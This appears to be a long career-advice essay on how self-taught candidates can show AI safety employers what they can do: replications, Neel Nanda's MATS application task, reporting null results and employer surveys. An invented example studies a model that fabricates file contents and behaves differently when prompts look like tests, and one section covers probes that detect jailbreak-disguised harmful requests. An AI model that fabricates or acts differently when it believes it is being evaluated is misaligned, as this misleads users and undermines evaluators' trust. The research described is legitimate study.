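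Almost none of this is visible in the finished repository. In the README, Rahtz mentions normalising rewards only in passing, as one step in how data moves through the program. The three "tricky parts" he names all concern how separate processes exchange data. A reader would see a correct program but couldn't tell that Rahtz had lost two months to a missing normalisation step, or that he found it by refusing to accept an improvement he couldn't explain. The commit history might show when the code changed, but probably not why. Someone who had copied the right lines from another project would have a repository that looked much the same.

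Marek had a similar moment when he noticed that his test-like prompts were also longer than the others. If his post gives only the corrected result, readers will assume that he controlled for length from the beginning. He should explain what made him suspicious and what he checked first.

### Engineering skill and research taste in the post

The clearest signs of engineering skill are in the repository and the practical parts of the post. Rahtz had to keep three processes running at once. In his README he explains his sensible decision to let the program discard video clips when nobody is ready to look at them, because clips are easy to replace, but never discard a person's choice. He also built on OpenAI's published code for the learning algorithm, and says so. In the post he advises others not to write that part themselves, since they would never know whether a failure came from the algorithm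 or from the rest of the system.

Rahtz also admits to mistakes. For several months he missed a bug in how the program ran several tasks at once, because he had ignored a small, steady fall in the number of frames it processed per second. While tidying the code, he also found that the reward predictor processed the two clips in a pair slightly differently when it should have treated them identically. Fixing this stopped the training from working at all, and he doesn't claim to know why.

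His account of debugging has more to do with research taste. A programmer who gets an answer in seconds can try one idea after another, but when each run takes ten hours, five wrong guesses can waste a week. Rahtz learned to list the possible causes, judge how likely each was, and start a run only when he knew which result would tell them apart. At one point he spent several days thinking without starting any runs. He wrote down the question each run was meant to answer and asked himself beforehand how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he looked for the likely cause and fixed it first.

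These habits show that Rahtz could design informative experiments. A replication is a much weaker test of whether he could choose a promising question, because someone else has already chosen it. He had hoped to become a better researcher but concluded that he had mostly become a better engineer. He thought that reading influential papers and writing critical summaries of them might have been better for his research skill. To improve at both research and engineering, he suggested finding an interesting paper with clean code and trying to extend it.

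Rahtz may have been too hard on himself, because he ends the README with several questions that the original paper left open. One is whether the reward predictor had learned anything general about Enduro or had simply memorised examples. A player's choices cover nearly every position a car can have on the track, so memorisation might be enough, and he proposes comparing the neural network with a much simpler method that ranks clips directly. That is a good research question, and it is easy to test. Shah didn't say which parts of the project had impressed him. It could have been the debugging, the questions, the clear writing or simply that Rahtz had finished.

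Unlike most pull requests, a replication shows that a candidate can persist when nothing works and nobody can tell them why. Marek's job already gives some evidence that he can code, so a replication with a full account of the failures would probably add more than a pull request.

### The applicants nobody wrote about

Both statements are old. Rahtz's code needs a version of Python that was outdated years ago, and alignment teams now work mostly on language models. But the kind of difficulty he met hasn't gone away. OpenAI later used a successor of the same method to train its language models, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that outsiders still struggled to reproduce it, partly because small coding details could make training unstable. A careful replication of recent work could still impress an employer for much the same reasons.

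A more serious problem is that Shah described one applicant who did well, without saying how many others had sent him replications or what happened to them. Such projects aren't rare. *pong from pixels without reading pong from pixels* describes how its author trained an agent with neural network code written from scratch, then read Rahtz's post for advice and moved on to a harder paper. The least successful attempts are the least likely to become public. If Rahtz had given up when his planned three months ran out, he might well have had a program that didn't learn and no post about it.

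Some of the people missing from Shah's story commented on Jones's post. One said Anthropic had turned them down for a research position five minutes earlier. Another, a self-taught web developer, described four frustrating years of looking for a way into the field. A third quoted an email from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, about its training programme. Around 500 people had applied for 30 places, and Redwood said it was turning away many who seemed "very promising and competent".

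## Neel Nanda's research task for MATS applicants

Neel Nanda asks everyone who applies to his MATS stream to do a research project for the application, much smaller than the eight-month project Rahtz took on unasked. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside trained models, and has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. When an applicant described applying to other streams in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda commented to warn readers that his own admissions process worked very differently.

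### The 2025 round

For the round that closed on 29 August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up with an executive summary, and could spend up to two extra hours on the summary. Time spent learning the subject beforehand didn't count toward the limit.

About 32 applicants would go on to a paid, five-week exploration phase held online. For the first three weeks they would study part-time and try small projects together, and for the last two they would work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda planned to choose about eight of them, based largely on their sprints, for a twelve-week research phase in Berkeley, where each pair would write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week. The application task therefore decides only who takes a second,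 much longer test. The sprint lets Nanda see whether someone who works well alone for 12 hours also works well with a partner for two weeks.

With these numbers, three quarters of the people in the exploration phase don't continue with Nanda. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who has his own stream, also interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take. Conmy particularly wants people who execute quickly, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach somebody to work fast.

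The following round had the same structure. In *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, Ha (2025) announced a deadline of 23 December, with about 32 places in the first phase and about eight in the second. The main change was a longer gap between the phases, almost three months instead of two, which would help anyone who has to give notice at work. Ha's announcement doesn't give the length of the task. Nanda described it as a ten-hour task in 2023, so the length has changed before.

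It is unclear whether Nanda will run another separate round. He has since added a note to his beginners' guide saying that applications are not open. MATS lists him among its mentors, but for the winter 2027 cohort it describes only its general process, with central tests for the Empirical track.

### An invented write-up

Nanda wrote that his ideal application "teaches me something new". In it, the applicant identifies a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the analysis clearly. He also said he values clear writing, taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. He gave applicants examples of successful past write-ups, which are worth reading for anyone applying. The write-up below is invented, including its numbers.

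Suppose that Marek applies. In his blog post, a model behaved "better" if it admitted that it couldn't open a file the user had asked about, instead of making up the contents. One of his three models did this more often when a prompt looked like a test, even after he had made the prompts equally long. He uses the task to find out why, and writes this summary:

> I reported earlier that this model is more honest when a prompt looks like a test. I now think I was wrong about the cause. My test-like prompts also had numbered lines. When I varied the two separately, numbering raised the share of honest answers by 23 percentage points and test-like wording raised it by 2, though I can't rule out an effect of up to 11 points for the wording. Adding the model's internal signal for numbering to unnumbered prompts raised honest answers from 46 to 63 per cent. A random signal of the same strength made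 almost no difference. A one-line instruction to admit when a file is missing works far better (85 per cent), so I don't suggest using the signal as a fix. I tested one model on one kind of question.

His main experiment used 100 prompts of each of four kinds, all of the same length. The table gives the percentage of honest answers.

| | No numbering | Numbered lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 46 | 69 |
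| Test-like wording | 48 | 71 |

Numbering adds 23 points in both rows, and test-like wording adds 2 points in both columns. With samples of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of wording is about −7 to 11 points, and the 11 in his summary is its upper bound.

He found the internal signal by averaging the model's activations on numbered prompts and on unnumbered prompts, then subtracting one average from the other. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered unnumbered prompts, a technique called steering. Beginners can do this too. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) sets newcomers a similar exercise, using 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones to make a small model sound more cheerful.

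### What each criterion looks like in practice

Marek's write-up could teach Nanda something new because an apparent reaction to being tested turned out to be a reaction to layout. Other people who test models with numbered questions would want to know that. Showing that steering works on a small model would have taught Nanda much less, because he already knows it does. A real applicant faced a similar risk. *August 2025 review* (2025) describes preparing a reproduction of two standard interpretability methods for a MATS application, with ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters). The reproduction shows competence, but anything new would probably have to come from the ablations.

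The clearest sign of good writing is that someone who reads only the summary knows what Marek found, how large the effect was and what he is unsure about. In his guide, Nanda warns that readers will remember only a few sentences, and recommends building a paper around one to three claims. He also thinks writers very often overestimate how much their readers know. Marek has worked with his prompts for months, so he could easily forget to explain what "test-like" means. A weaker application would open with a page on how language models work and not mention the numbering until page six.

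Nanda uses "taste" to mean choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. Marek's problem, stopping models from realising they are being tested, is a safe choice because MATS gives it as an example of work Nanda might supervise. Marek's decisions are harder to see in a finished write-up unless he reports them. He could mention that he noticed the numbering by reading forty of the model's answers before running anything. He could also admit to an approach he dropped after two hours. Nanda tells beginners to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, so an abandoned attempt may count in Marek's favour.

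Nanda selects for taste, which may seem odd given his advice to beginners. When a reader of the guide asked how a beginner could tell whether a question was worth studying, he replied that this was a matter of taste and recommended "just not caring" at first. He also thinks a supervisor can supply taste to a junior researcher, because it takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use. In an hour and a half a week, Nanda can tell a pair that their question is dull, but he can't write their code. On this reasoning, he should care less about a brilliant choice of problem than about sensible decisions between meetings. He also gave applicants a long list of suggested problems, so a beginner could choose a question from it and still show judgement in the work.

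*Technical skill* includes avoiding errors that are easy to miss. For example, each family of open models uses its own conversation format, and Nanda warns that the wrong format can make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing. Marek could check for this by running his model on a public benchmark and comparing its score with the published one. Nanda would learn more from a sentence about that check than from a list of the software libraries Marek used.

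Nanda lists truth-seeking and scepticism separately, although they overlap. One distinction is that a sceptical researcher looks for other explanations of a result, while a truth-seeking one accepts whichever explanation survives. Marek shows scepticism by varying wording and numbering separately and by trying a random signal, and he shows truth-seeking by withdrawing his own published claim at the start of his summary. An applicant could be sceptical without being truth-seeking, for example by running every control but hiding the awkward result in an appendix. Nanda's guide gives a lot of advice on doubting one's own results, most bluntly to treat each one as false until proven otherwise.

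Finally, pragmatism means using the simplest method that answers the question. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models in favour of work that could make today's models safer, with progress measured on tasks that researchers can test. In his instructions to applicants, Nanda warned that it is easy to waste effort on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activations into more interpretable parts, when something simpler would do as well or better. Marek's four-cell table is a very simple experiment, and it provides most of his evidence. His comparison of steering with a one-line instruction is also pragmatic, since there is little reason to use steering if a sentence in the prompt works better.

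### Why existing work faces a higher standard

Applicants may submit interpretability work they have already done, but Nanda holds it to a higher standard, most likely because it took longer. A result that would be impressive after the 12 hours the task allows may be ordinary after much more time. If Marek spent ten hours a week on his original experiment for four months, he spent about 170 hours on it, or 14 times what the task allows.

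Existing work is also harder to interpret. A friend or supervisor may have suggested the best experiment, and an applicant with five old projects will submit only the best one. A fresh task gives Nanda a better idea of what one person can do in a given time, which is close to what he needs to know about someone who will have twelve weeks to write a paper.

The time limit, however, doesn't make applicants fully comparable. They can spend as long as they like learning beforehand, so one person may start the task with months of practice and another with a weekend's. Marek would start with prompts he had already written and a puzzle he had already found, so he ought to say which parts came from his earlier project. An applicant working at home could also work well past 20 hours, and the write-up might not show it.

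Submitting old work makes most sense for someone who already has an excellent paper. It would be a poor choice for Marek, because his original experiment studies only a model's behaviour. Nanda is happy for researchers to use methods that don't involve a model's internals, but an applicant still has to make progress on an interpretability problem.

### Who got in

Nanda says he welcomes people of all backgrounds and levels of experience, and wants the most promising applicants, not the ones who look best on paper. As evidence, he lists the backgrounds of the fellows in his four most recent cohorts as of the August 2025 round. The list covers 33 people, about as many as expected from four research phases of eight.

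The largest group was nine PhD students or recent PhD graduates in machine learning. There were seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, three independent researchers, three master's students in machine learning and two quantitative traders. The other four were a physics PhD student, a machine learning postdoc, a neuroscience postdoc and a former entrepreneur. About two thirds were at a university or had recently left one.

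This shows that Nanda takes people without the usual credentials, but not how many were self-taught, since an independent researcher may have a doctorate and an undergraduate may have learned interpretability entirely from blog posts. Nanda adds that five of his eight fellows in the summer 2025 cohort had minimal interpretability experience when they arrived, though those five could include a PhD student who had spent years in another area of machine learning.

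As with Anthropic's staff figures, the numbers can't show whether Nanda favours any group, because he doesn't say how many people from each group applied. Five engineers would be an excellent result if 25 had applied, but a poor one if 250 had.

Even knowing how many engineers and PhDs applied wouldn't show whether the process is biased against engineers. Engineers might get in less often because their write-ups were worse, which would be fair if the task measures the right things. Or they might get in as often as PhDs despite submitting better write-ups, and the equal success rates would hide a bias against them. To detect bias, someone would need to grade the write-ups without knowing who wrote them, then check whether engineers and PhDs with the same grade were equally likely to be admitted. MATS's stream-by-stream analysis of selection can't answer this because it leaves out Nanda, whose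 process runs in parallel with MATS's own.

The format also affects who applies. The twelve hours of work that a student can finish in a weekend may take a parent with a job a month of evenings. Nanda warns that people who work full-time may struggle to fit in the exploration phase, and that most of its events take place between 5pm and 8pm in the UK, which is inconvenient for people in Asia. Marek would have to take two weeks off for the sprint before knowing whether he had a place in the research phase. The pay helps a little, since people whom Nanda turned down after the training phase in an earlier round were due $4,800 for their time, according to MATS.

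### The task compared with a CV and with public work

In his 2023 comment on Hobbhahn's post, Nanda wrote that the difference between what he learned from his work task and what he learned from a CV alone was "like night and day". Two years later, he wrote in his guide that public research output "is your best credential" for getting a job, a PhD place or a mentor. He called it clear and concrete proof of competence, whether the author did the work in a prestigious PhD programme or alone.

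These claims are compatible, because Nanda compares the task with a CV, and public work with other credentials such as a degree. He doesn't compare the task with public work in either place, though Marek would most like to know about that comparison. The best evidence is Nanda's own behaviour. He discounts existing work when people submit it, and his automatic reply to emails asking for mentorship is "please apply to my MATS cohort". Even a very good blog post is therefore unlikely to substitute for the task in Marek's application.

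Nanda recommends a different way of contacting researchers who get less email. He suggests writing to a paper's first author, who is usually more junior than the last author, and asking for something small, such as a chat about the paper. He thinks linking to research that builds on the recipient's own work is a good way to show real interest, and "very flattering". Few junior researchers set a 12-hour task for people who email them, so public work may be the only evidence they have about a candidate.

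Public work is appealing partly because candidates can reuse it. Marek, for example, can send the same blog post to every mentor and employer. If they all set a task like Nanda's instead, applicants would have time for little else. Suppose that 320 people apply for his 32 places and each spends 12 hours on the task. Together they do 3,840 hours of work, or about two years for one full-time employee, and 288 of them don't get in.

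Nanda says that he designed the task to be worth doing whatever the outcome, and that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career, though he presumably knows this only from those who wrote to him. A better argument for doing the task is that the write-up can become public work. *August 2025 review* describes continuing the experiments while waiting to hear about the exploration phase, so as to have new results either way. If Marek were rejected, he could publish his correction about the numbered lines and have a better portfolio than before he applied.

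Nanda's task falls between a portfolio and the standardised tests that MATS gives its other Empirical applicants. When everyone answers the same question, graders can compare the answers easily but can't see who would have chosen a good question. A portfolio shows what people choose to work on, but it may have taken them a week or a year. Nanda lets applicants choose their question but limits their time. The drawback is that he has to compare an experiment on numbered lines with, say, a study of how a model does arithmetic, and decide which shows more promise. He describes the result as "super noisy", though he learns much more from it than from a CV, and he encourages unsuccessful applicants to try again.

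### What Nanda thinks hiring managers look for

Near the end of the guide, Nanda says that hiring managers must make decisions with little information, while every applicant wants to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore have to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. He thinks the best way to provide it is to do good research and share it publicly. If a candidate's track record is good enough, interviews may only need to check for warning signs and confirm that the candidate can write code and run experiments.

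Nanda thinks the best sign of research skill is a record of projects taken from start to finish, and that papers are a great way to show it. Beginners can start with blog posts, but he believes people overestimate how good a project must be to be worth turning into a preprint or a workshop paper. (Workshops are small meetings attached to the big conferences, with much lower standards for acceptance.) Turning a high-quality blog post into a preprint takes little extra effort and makes it easier for other people to recognise as research. Marek could do this with his corrected experiment.

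Managers also look for productivity and conscientiousness, which Nanda considers incredibly important and very hard to judge in an interview. As evidence, he suggests a public record of doing interesting things and references from people the manager trusts. Marek has no such reference, so the public record of his four months' work matters more.

The rest of the list mostly matches the criteria for the task. Managers want people who can design good experiments, know the main ideas and papers in interpretability, and can criticise research constructively, including their own. The exception is engineering. Nanda distinguishes between writing experiment code quickly in a notebook (a document that mixes short pieces of code with their output) and what he calls *deep engineering skill*, the ability to navigate a large codebase, design complex software and write code that others can maintain. Deep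 skill matters much more at a large company than in academic or independent research. Lacking it is one of the most common reasons his own team doesn't hire researchers who otherwise seem promising.

Nanda's MATS task hardly tests engineering skill. Applicants spend twelve hours on a small problem, which calls for quick notebook code, as do most of the projects he recommends to beginners. He acknowledges in the guide that his curriculum prepares people for independent research, which is often enough for academic labs, but that most industry labs require significantly stronger engineering. So a candidate could do excellent work on the task, win a place, publish a paper under his supervision and still fall short of what his team at Google DeepMind requires.

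Nanda says he has no great advice on closing this gap, beyond working in larger codebases and programming with more experienced people. He expects AI systems to automate deep engineering skill later than the shallow kind, so he doesn't think candidates can wait for the requirement to disappear. As with Anthropic's engineering roles, Marek's day job may help him here, because he has spent years maintaining payroll software that other people wrote. His blog post and his write-up for Nanda wouldn't show this, so he should mention it on his CV.

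## Reporting null and failed results

Few employers mention null results, but in its advertisement for interpretability scientists Anthropic asks for people who like writing up their results "even when they're null". It lists this among things that may make someone a good fit, so it is a preference, not a requirement. Anthropic may be thinking mainly of reports to colleagues, because the job involves communicating results both internally and publicly. On a team that shares a few large projects, someone can lose a month to an approach that a colleague has already tried without success and not reported.

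Nanda says a careful negative result often raises his opinion of a researcher, while an exaggerated result lowers it. He considers a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result much better than a poorly supported positive one. In his experience, people often strain to find something positive because they mistakenly believe nothing else is worth sharing.

### Nanda's advice on doubting results

Nanda's rule of treating every result as false until proven otherwise takes effort to follow. In *My Research Process* (April 2025), he warns that researchers who don't actively resist their own bias risk making their work worthless.

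He is most suspicious of exciting results, because most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting. Suppose half of a beginner's results are true, and 10 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones look exciting. Out of 200 results, 10 would be exciting and true and 30 would be exciting and false, so an exciting result would have a one in four chance of being right.

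Much of Nanda's practical advice concerns baselines, the simpler methods that a new method has to beat, like the one-line instruction that Marek compared with steering. He says researchers should put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into tuning their own method. He also recommends ablating each part of a complicated method. He cites a method for making models unlearn information. Its inventors thought it worked by finding a meaningful direction in the model's activations, but later researchers found that a random direction did just as well, provided it was strong enough to break the model. In the invented example, Marek's write-up for Nanda includes a random signal to guard against the same mistake.

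Researchers should always include some randomly chosen examples, in an appendix if space is short, to show that they haven't cherry-picked. They should also track which results they had before settling on a claim and which came afterwards, because a prediction that comes true is more impressive than an explanation made up later.

People can cherry-pick whole experiments too. In Marek's blog post, the effect of test-like wording survived in one model out of three. If the wording made no difference in any of them, and he used the usual statistical threshold, which gives each experiment a 5 per cent chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Readers can work that out only if Marek reports the two models in which the effect disappeared.

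### Nulls, small experiments and bugs

Marek writes that the effect vanished in two models. This could mean that the wording makes little difference, that he used too few prompts to detect a difference, or that a fault in his code kept him from testing the wording. In all three cases, his graph would show two bars of about the same height.

Suppose one of these models gives honest answers about half the time under either wording. If Marek uses *n* prompts of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends this far in each direction:

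1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 100 prompts of each kind and about 4 with 1,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so ten times as many prompts make the interval only about three times narrower.

If he sees no difference with 100 prompts of each kind, test-like wording could still raise or lower honesty by 10 points. With 1,000 of each, he can rule out an effect of that size. If the true difference were 10 points, he would miss it about 70 per cent of the time with the smaller experiment and less than 1 per cent of the time with the larger one. He could reasonably summarise the larger experiment as "test-like wording has no effect of more than about 4 points". For the smaller one, he should say that he found no difference but could have missed one of up to 14 points, which helps the next person decide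 how many prompts to use.

The formula assumes the prompts are independent. If Marek made his 1,000 prompts of each kind by rewording 20 templates, and the model responded the same way to every version of a template, he would in effect have only 20 of each kind. The interval would be about 31 points either way.

Testing more prompts doesn't help if the script has a bug. If the script drops whatever he adds to a prompt, for example, the model sees the same text in both conditions, and with 1,000 prompts he would get a narrow interval around zero that looks like a strong null result. The best protection is to include a change that ought to have a large effect, such as a one-line instruction to admit when a file is missing. If that also appears to have no effect, he should suspect the script. Rahtz's agent failed to learn for a couple of months because of faulty normalisation. If Rahtz had given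 up and published at that point, readers might have mistaken his bug for evidence against the method.

### A self-taught candidate's failed projects

The blogger BorisTheBrave spent part of 2025 on sabbatical, teaching himself AI safety. In June he published *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, which covers three projects he had dropped but thought were still informative.

The first began with a paper by Subhash Kantamneni, who had found that language models add numbers with a kind of trigonometry, representing each number partly as angles, like the hands of several clocks. Adding the logarithms of two numbers corresponds to multiplying them, so Boris wondered whether models multiply by doing the same with logarithms. He adapted the original code and found what he called fairly strong evidence for a direction in the model's activations that tracked the logarithm of a number.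 But his ablations showed no significant impact, and he found no sign of the angles. He concluded that models probably don't multiply the way they add, and gave reasons, including that the kind of network he studied can't easily compute logarithms.

Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it, so it is useful that he checked both. He doesn't say in the post how large an effect his ablations could have missed, so a reader who doesn't open the linked write-up can't tell whether the null is informative or the test was too weak.

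For the second project, Boris trained a small model to memorise random true-or-false facts, hoping to learn why it is so hard to understand how language models store facts. Nanda had told him the problem was "cursed", and Boris came to agree, because what the model learned depended on meaningless coincidences among the random facts. He also measured how much a model could memorise and got about two bits per parameter, so a model with 1,000 adjustable numbers could hold about 2,000 such facts. He later discovered that this was a standard result, which he might have found beforehand by searching the literature.

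In the third, he tried a new type of sparse autoencoder that needs less compute, described in an advance copy of a paper. He improved one measure of its accuracy by 10 per cent, then stopped because he wasn't convinced that the features it found were good enough to justify more time. He presents stopping as a decision about priorities.

Boris's post describes each project in a few paragraphs, with links to a brief write-up and code. One commenter wanted more posts about failures but objected to the title, because projects with write-ups and code had already got further than most failed ones. The commenter was more curious about projects that had ended earlier, and wanted to see admissions like "I made an obvious blunder or bad decision". Newcomers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and the experts who could best correct them don't notice some of them.

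The commenter also wanted the file names in an appendix to link to the notebooks, and was surprised that Boris seemed to have almost no technical collaborators, since teamwork is a skill worth developing. Boris replied that he had tried to join projects but scheduling conflicts had prevented it. The commenter noticed only late in the review that one of the three code repositories was private. Candidates can avoid this problem by opening their own links while logged out.

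Boris responded to some of the complaints in his next round-up, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*, by changing "failed" to "minor" in the title and being more specific about what went wrong. He had tried to make a model pay more attention to chosen words by steering it toward the way it represents capital letters. After some promising early results, he moved to a more advanced model, where any steering made the text less prominent. He presumed that steering had pushed the model's activations so far from their usual range that the model could hardly read the text. He also thought capitalisation itself might be causing problems, because models can split a capitalised word into different pieces from the same word in lower case. After a break, he tried a second method of finding the steering direction and reported much the same result. One reader liked the projects but found it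 hard to call them safety research, and thought they were mainly valuable for building general machine-learning skill.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a negative result about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites another model's activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. Shah and Nanda, who both hire, are among the eight authors.

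The team had put a lot of work into the method and wanted to know whether it had any practical use. They tested it on detecting harmful user requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. They compared detectors built on the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They trained on 4,046 examples and used 3,850 of an unfamiliar kind for the hardest test.

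The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples.

The probe's success makes the result informative because it rules out two explanations for the autoencoder's poor performance: that the activations lacked the information, and that the task was impossible. The team also considered whether they had treated the autoencoder unfairly, since they had trained it without a model's replies in conversations. Retraining it on such replies and separately adjusting the existing version both helped, but the adjustment closed only about half the gap.

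They also report one success. The autoencoder helped them notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which a detector could have exploited. They removed these differences, and admit that doing so may have helped the probe. They say their negative result wouldn't have been enough on its own to change their direction. Together with similar findings by other groups, it led them to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping the method as a tool.

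Smith and colleagues published this as informal notes because they didn't think it would make a good paper. In an earlier update, from April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published replications and negative results that didn't meet its standard for a paper. If researchers at a leading company publish such work informally, a self-taught candidate needn't be embarrassed to publish a null result in a blog post.

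A candidate couldn't match the scale of the DeepMind work, but could copy its design. Boris didn't test a rival method to show that his ablations could have detected anything. Marek's follow-up did, and the one-line instruction worked far better than steering, which gave him a small but clear negative result about steering as a fix.

### Whether employers reward this honesty

None of the employers and mentors discussed so far has described hiring or rejecting anyone because of a negative result. Two cases come close.

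In the first, Kantamneni and Josh Engels tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets as fellows in Nanda's MATS stream. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results repeatedly misled them until they tried harder to find a strong baseline. In one test, adding the autoencoder's features at first seemed to win 19.6 per cent of comparisons, but the figure fell to 8.7 per cent when they let the rival methods use the whole passage of text too. They had wanted the autoencoders to win and found this discouraging, but decided that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution".

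By September 2025 Engels had joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda mentions that Engels already had several great interpretability papers before he became a fellow, and any of them could have mattered more than his honesty in getting him the job.

Boris, the other case, had joined MATS by the time he answered the comments on his failures, and he went on to work with Redwood Research. A commenter thought one of his projects, apparently the one on multiplication, was his submission to Nanda's stream. He may have got his place before he published the post, and nobody has said what role the negative results played. The post did lead the commenter to offer to introduce him to people or programmes that could support his research, if he had a concrete plan.

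Hiring managers say they prefer honest reporting, but this preference hasn't been measured. Measuring it would be difficult because employers can't see the experiments a candidate left out. A candidate whose portfolio contains only successes may have chosen good questions or hidden the failures.

Candidates also face pressure to produce positive results. In the same call for applicants, Nanda says that his typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a top machine-learning venue. MATS lists publications first among the ways for applicants to show that they can "produce meaningful results". A null result can be meaningful, but an applicant with one free month may not want to risk a mentor disagreeing.

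Null results can lead to major publications. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) presented their negative findings in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They also noted that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on the practical value of the method. But they needed far more evidence than a beginner is likely to have. Testing 100 prompts of each kind is enough to clearly distinguish a 23-point difference, like the one Marek found for numbered lines, from zero. To show that a change makes no difference larger than 5 points, he would need nearly 800 of each. Even after the team's many tests, readers of the blog post raised objections. One argued that a perfect autoencoder might still have lost on this task, and another that the researchers should have tried more than one layer of the model.

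A project that is worth reading only if it proves that an effect doesn't exist is therefore risky for someone working in the evenings. Marek's original experiment was safer, because his correction for length would have been worth reporting whether the effect survived in all three models, one, or none.

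## Employer surveys: advice to publish and reliance on references

Two surveys of AI safety employers seem to give Marek conflicting advice. *Survey results* (September 2025), a newsletter from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that 38 leaders of organisations strongly urged job hunters to make their work public. MATS interviewed employers late that year and concluded that they learn far more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's endorsement, than from credentials, job interviews or even publications. Marek has a blog post, but nobody in the field has worked with him.

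### Whom the two surveys asked

Barnes, who wrote the newsletter, ran the survey with Benjamin Todd. They asked whom the organisations expected to hire in the coming years, how people could prepare for those jobs, and which qualities were hardest to find. The respondents are called "hiring managers" in the title of a later repost, but people running organisations in its text. The head of an organisation may meet only the finalists and know little about the applicants rejected earlier.

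The leaders took a broad view of public work, suggesting blog posts, comments, videos, useful tools and things built with AI. Barnes explains that employers need to know a candidate can do the work and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable". Most of that description concerns character, so a comment under someone else's post can count. Marek could show that he is reasonable by how he answers a critic.

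The leaders may not have been thinking of researchers when they advised people to publish. The people they found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several said that a course or fellowship could teach talented people enough about AI to get hired, but Barnes excludes technical research jobs from that claim. He doesn't exclude them from the advice to publish, but he also doesn't say which jobs the respondents had in mind or how many of the 38 gave that advice.

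The MATS interviews are closer to Marek's situation because most concerned technical roles. John Teichman conducted all 23 and wrote the analysis. He talked mainly to founders, team leads, programme leads and hiring managers at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, so they may include more with friendly ties to MATS than a random sample would. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees preferred references.

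The surveys probably differ largely because they had different purposes. Barnes wanted advice for job hunters. A leader can usefully tell thousands of strangers to publish, but not to have already worked with someone the leader trusts. Teichman wanted to know what held back hiring and how programmes like MATS could help, so respondents had more reason to mention references. The same person could have given both answers, and the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey did also tell candidates to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington.

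Both surveys record what employers say they prefer, and neither counts how many of the people those employers hired or rejected had public work or a trusted referee.

### Why employers want people they have seen at work

MATS attributes the reliance on references to the shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors. Each senior person can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse. More funding doesn't solve this, because a grant can pay a new recruit's salary without adding anyone to supervise them.

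The same shortage makes a bad hire damaging, because a recruit who struggles takes up the senior researchers' time. So employers want to know beforehand how much help a candidate will need. A finished paper is poor evidence of this, since a supervisor may have rescued it several times, but someone who worked on it with the candidate would know how much help they needed.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, described the same problem in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that once an organisation reaches a certain size, it mainly asks whether a person is good enough to justify the extra management. He believed one manager on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18 direct reports. Meeting each of them for half an hour would take nine hours a week. Kidd also helped direct and edit Teichman's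 analysis, so the interview adds detail but isn't independent confirmation.

The more harm a bad hire would do, the more confident an employer needs to be in a candidate. Suppose a good hire adds 1 unit of value to an organisation and a bad one removes 1. The organisation should then hire anyone who is more likely than not to be good. If a bad hire removes 3 units instead, the candidate's probability *p* of being good has to exceed 75 per cent, the point at which *p* = 3(1 − *p*). An applicant with a 60 per cent chance of being good would be hired in the first case but rejected in the second.

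Employers can take this caution too far. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, mostly from outside research. It includes accounts of employers who explicitly prefer leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. A commenter who had worked in regulated finance wrote that employers there see bad hires largely as a normal part of doing business and worry more about empty posts. An empty post does harm the organisation, and if that harm counts as 1 in the calculation above, the required chance falls from 75 per cent to 50.

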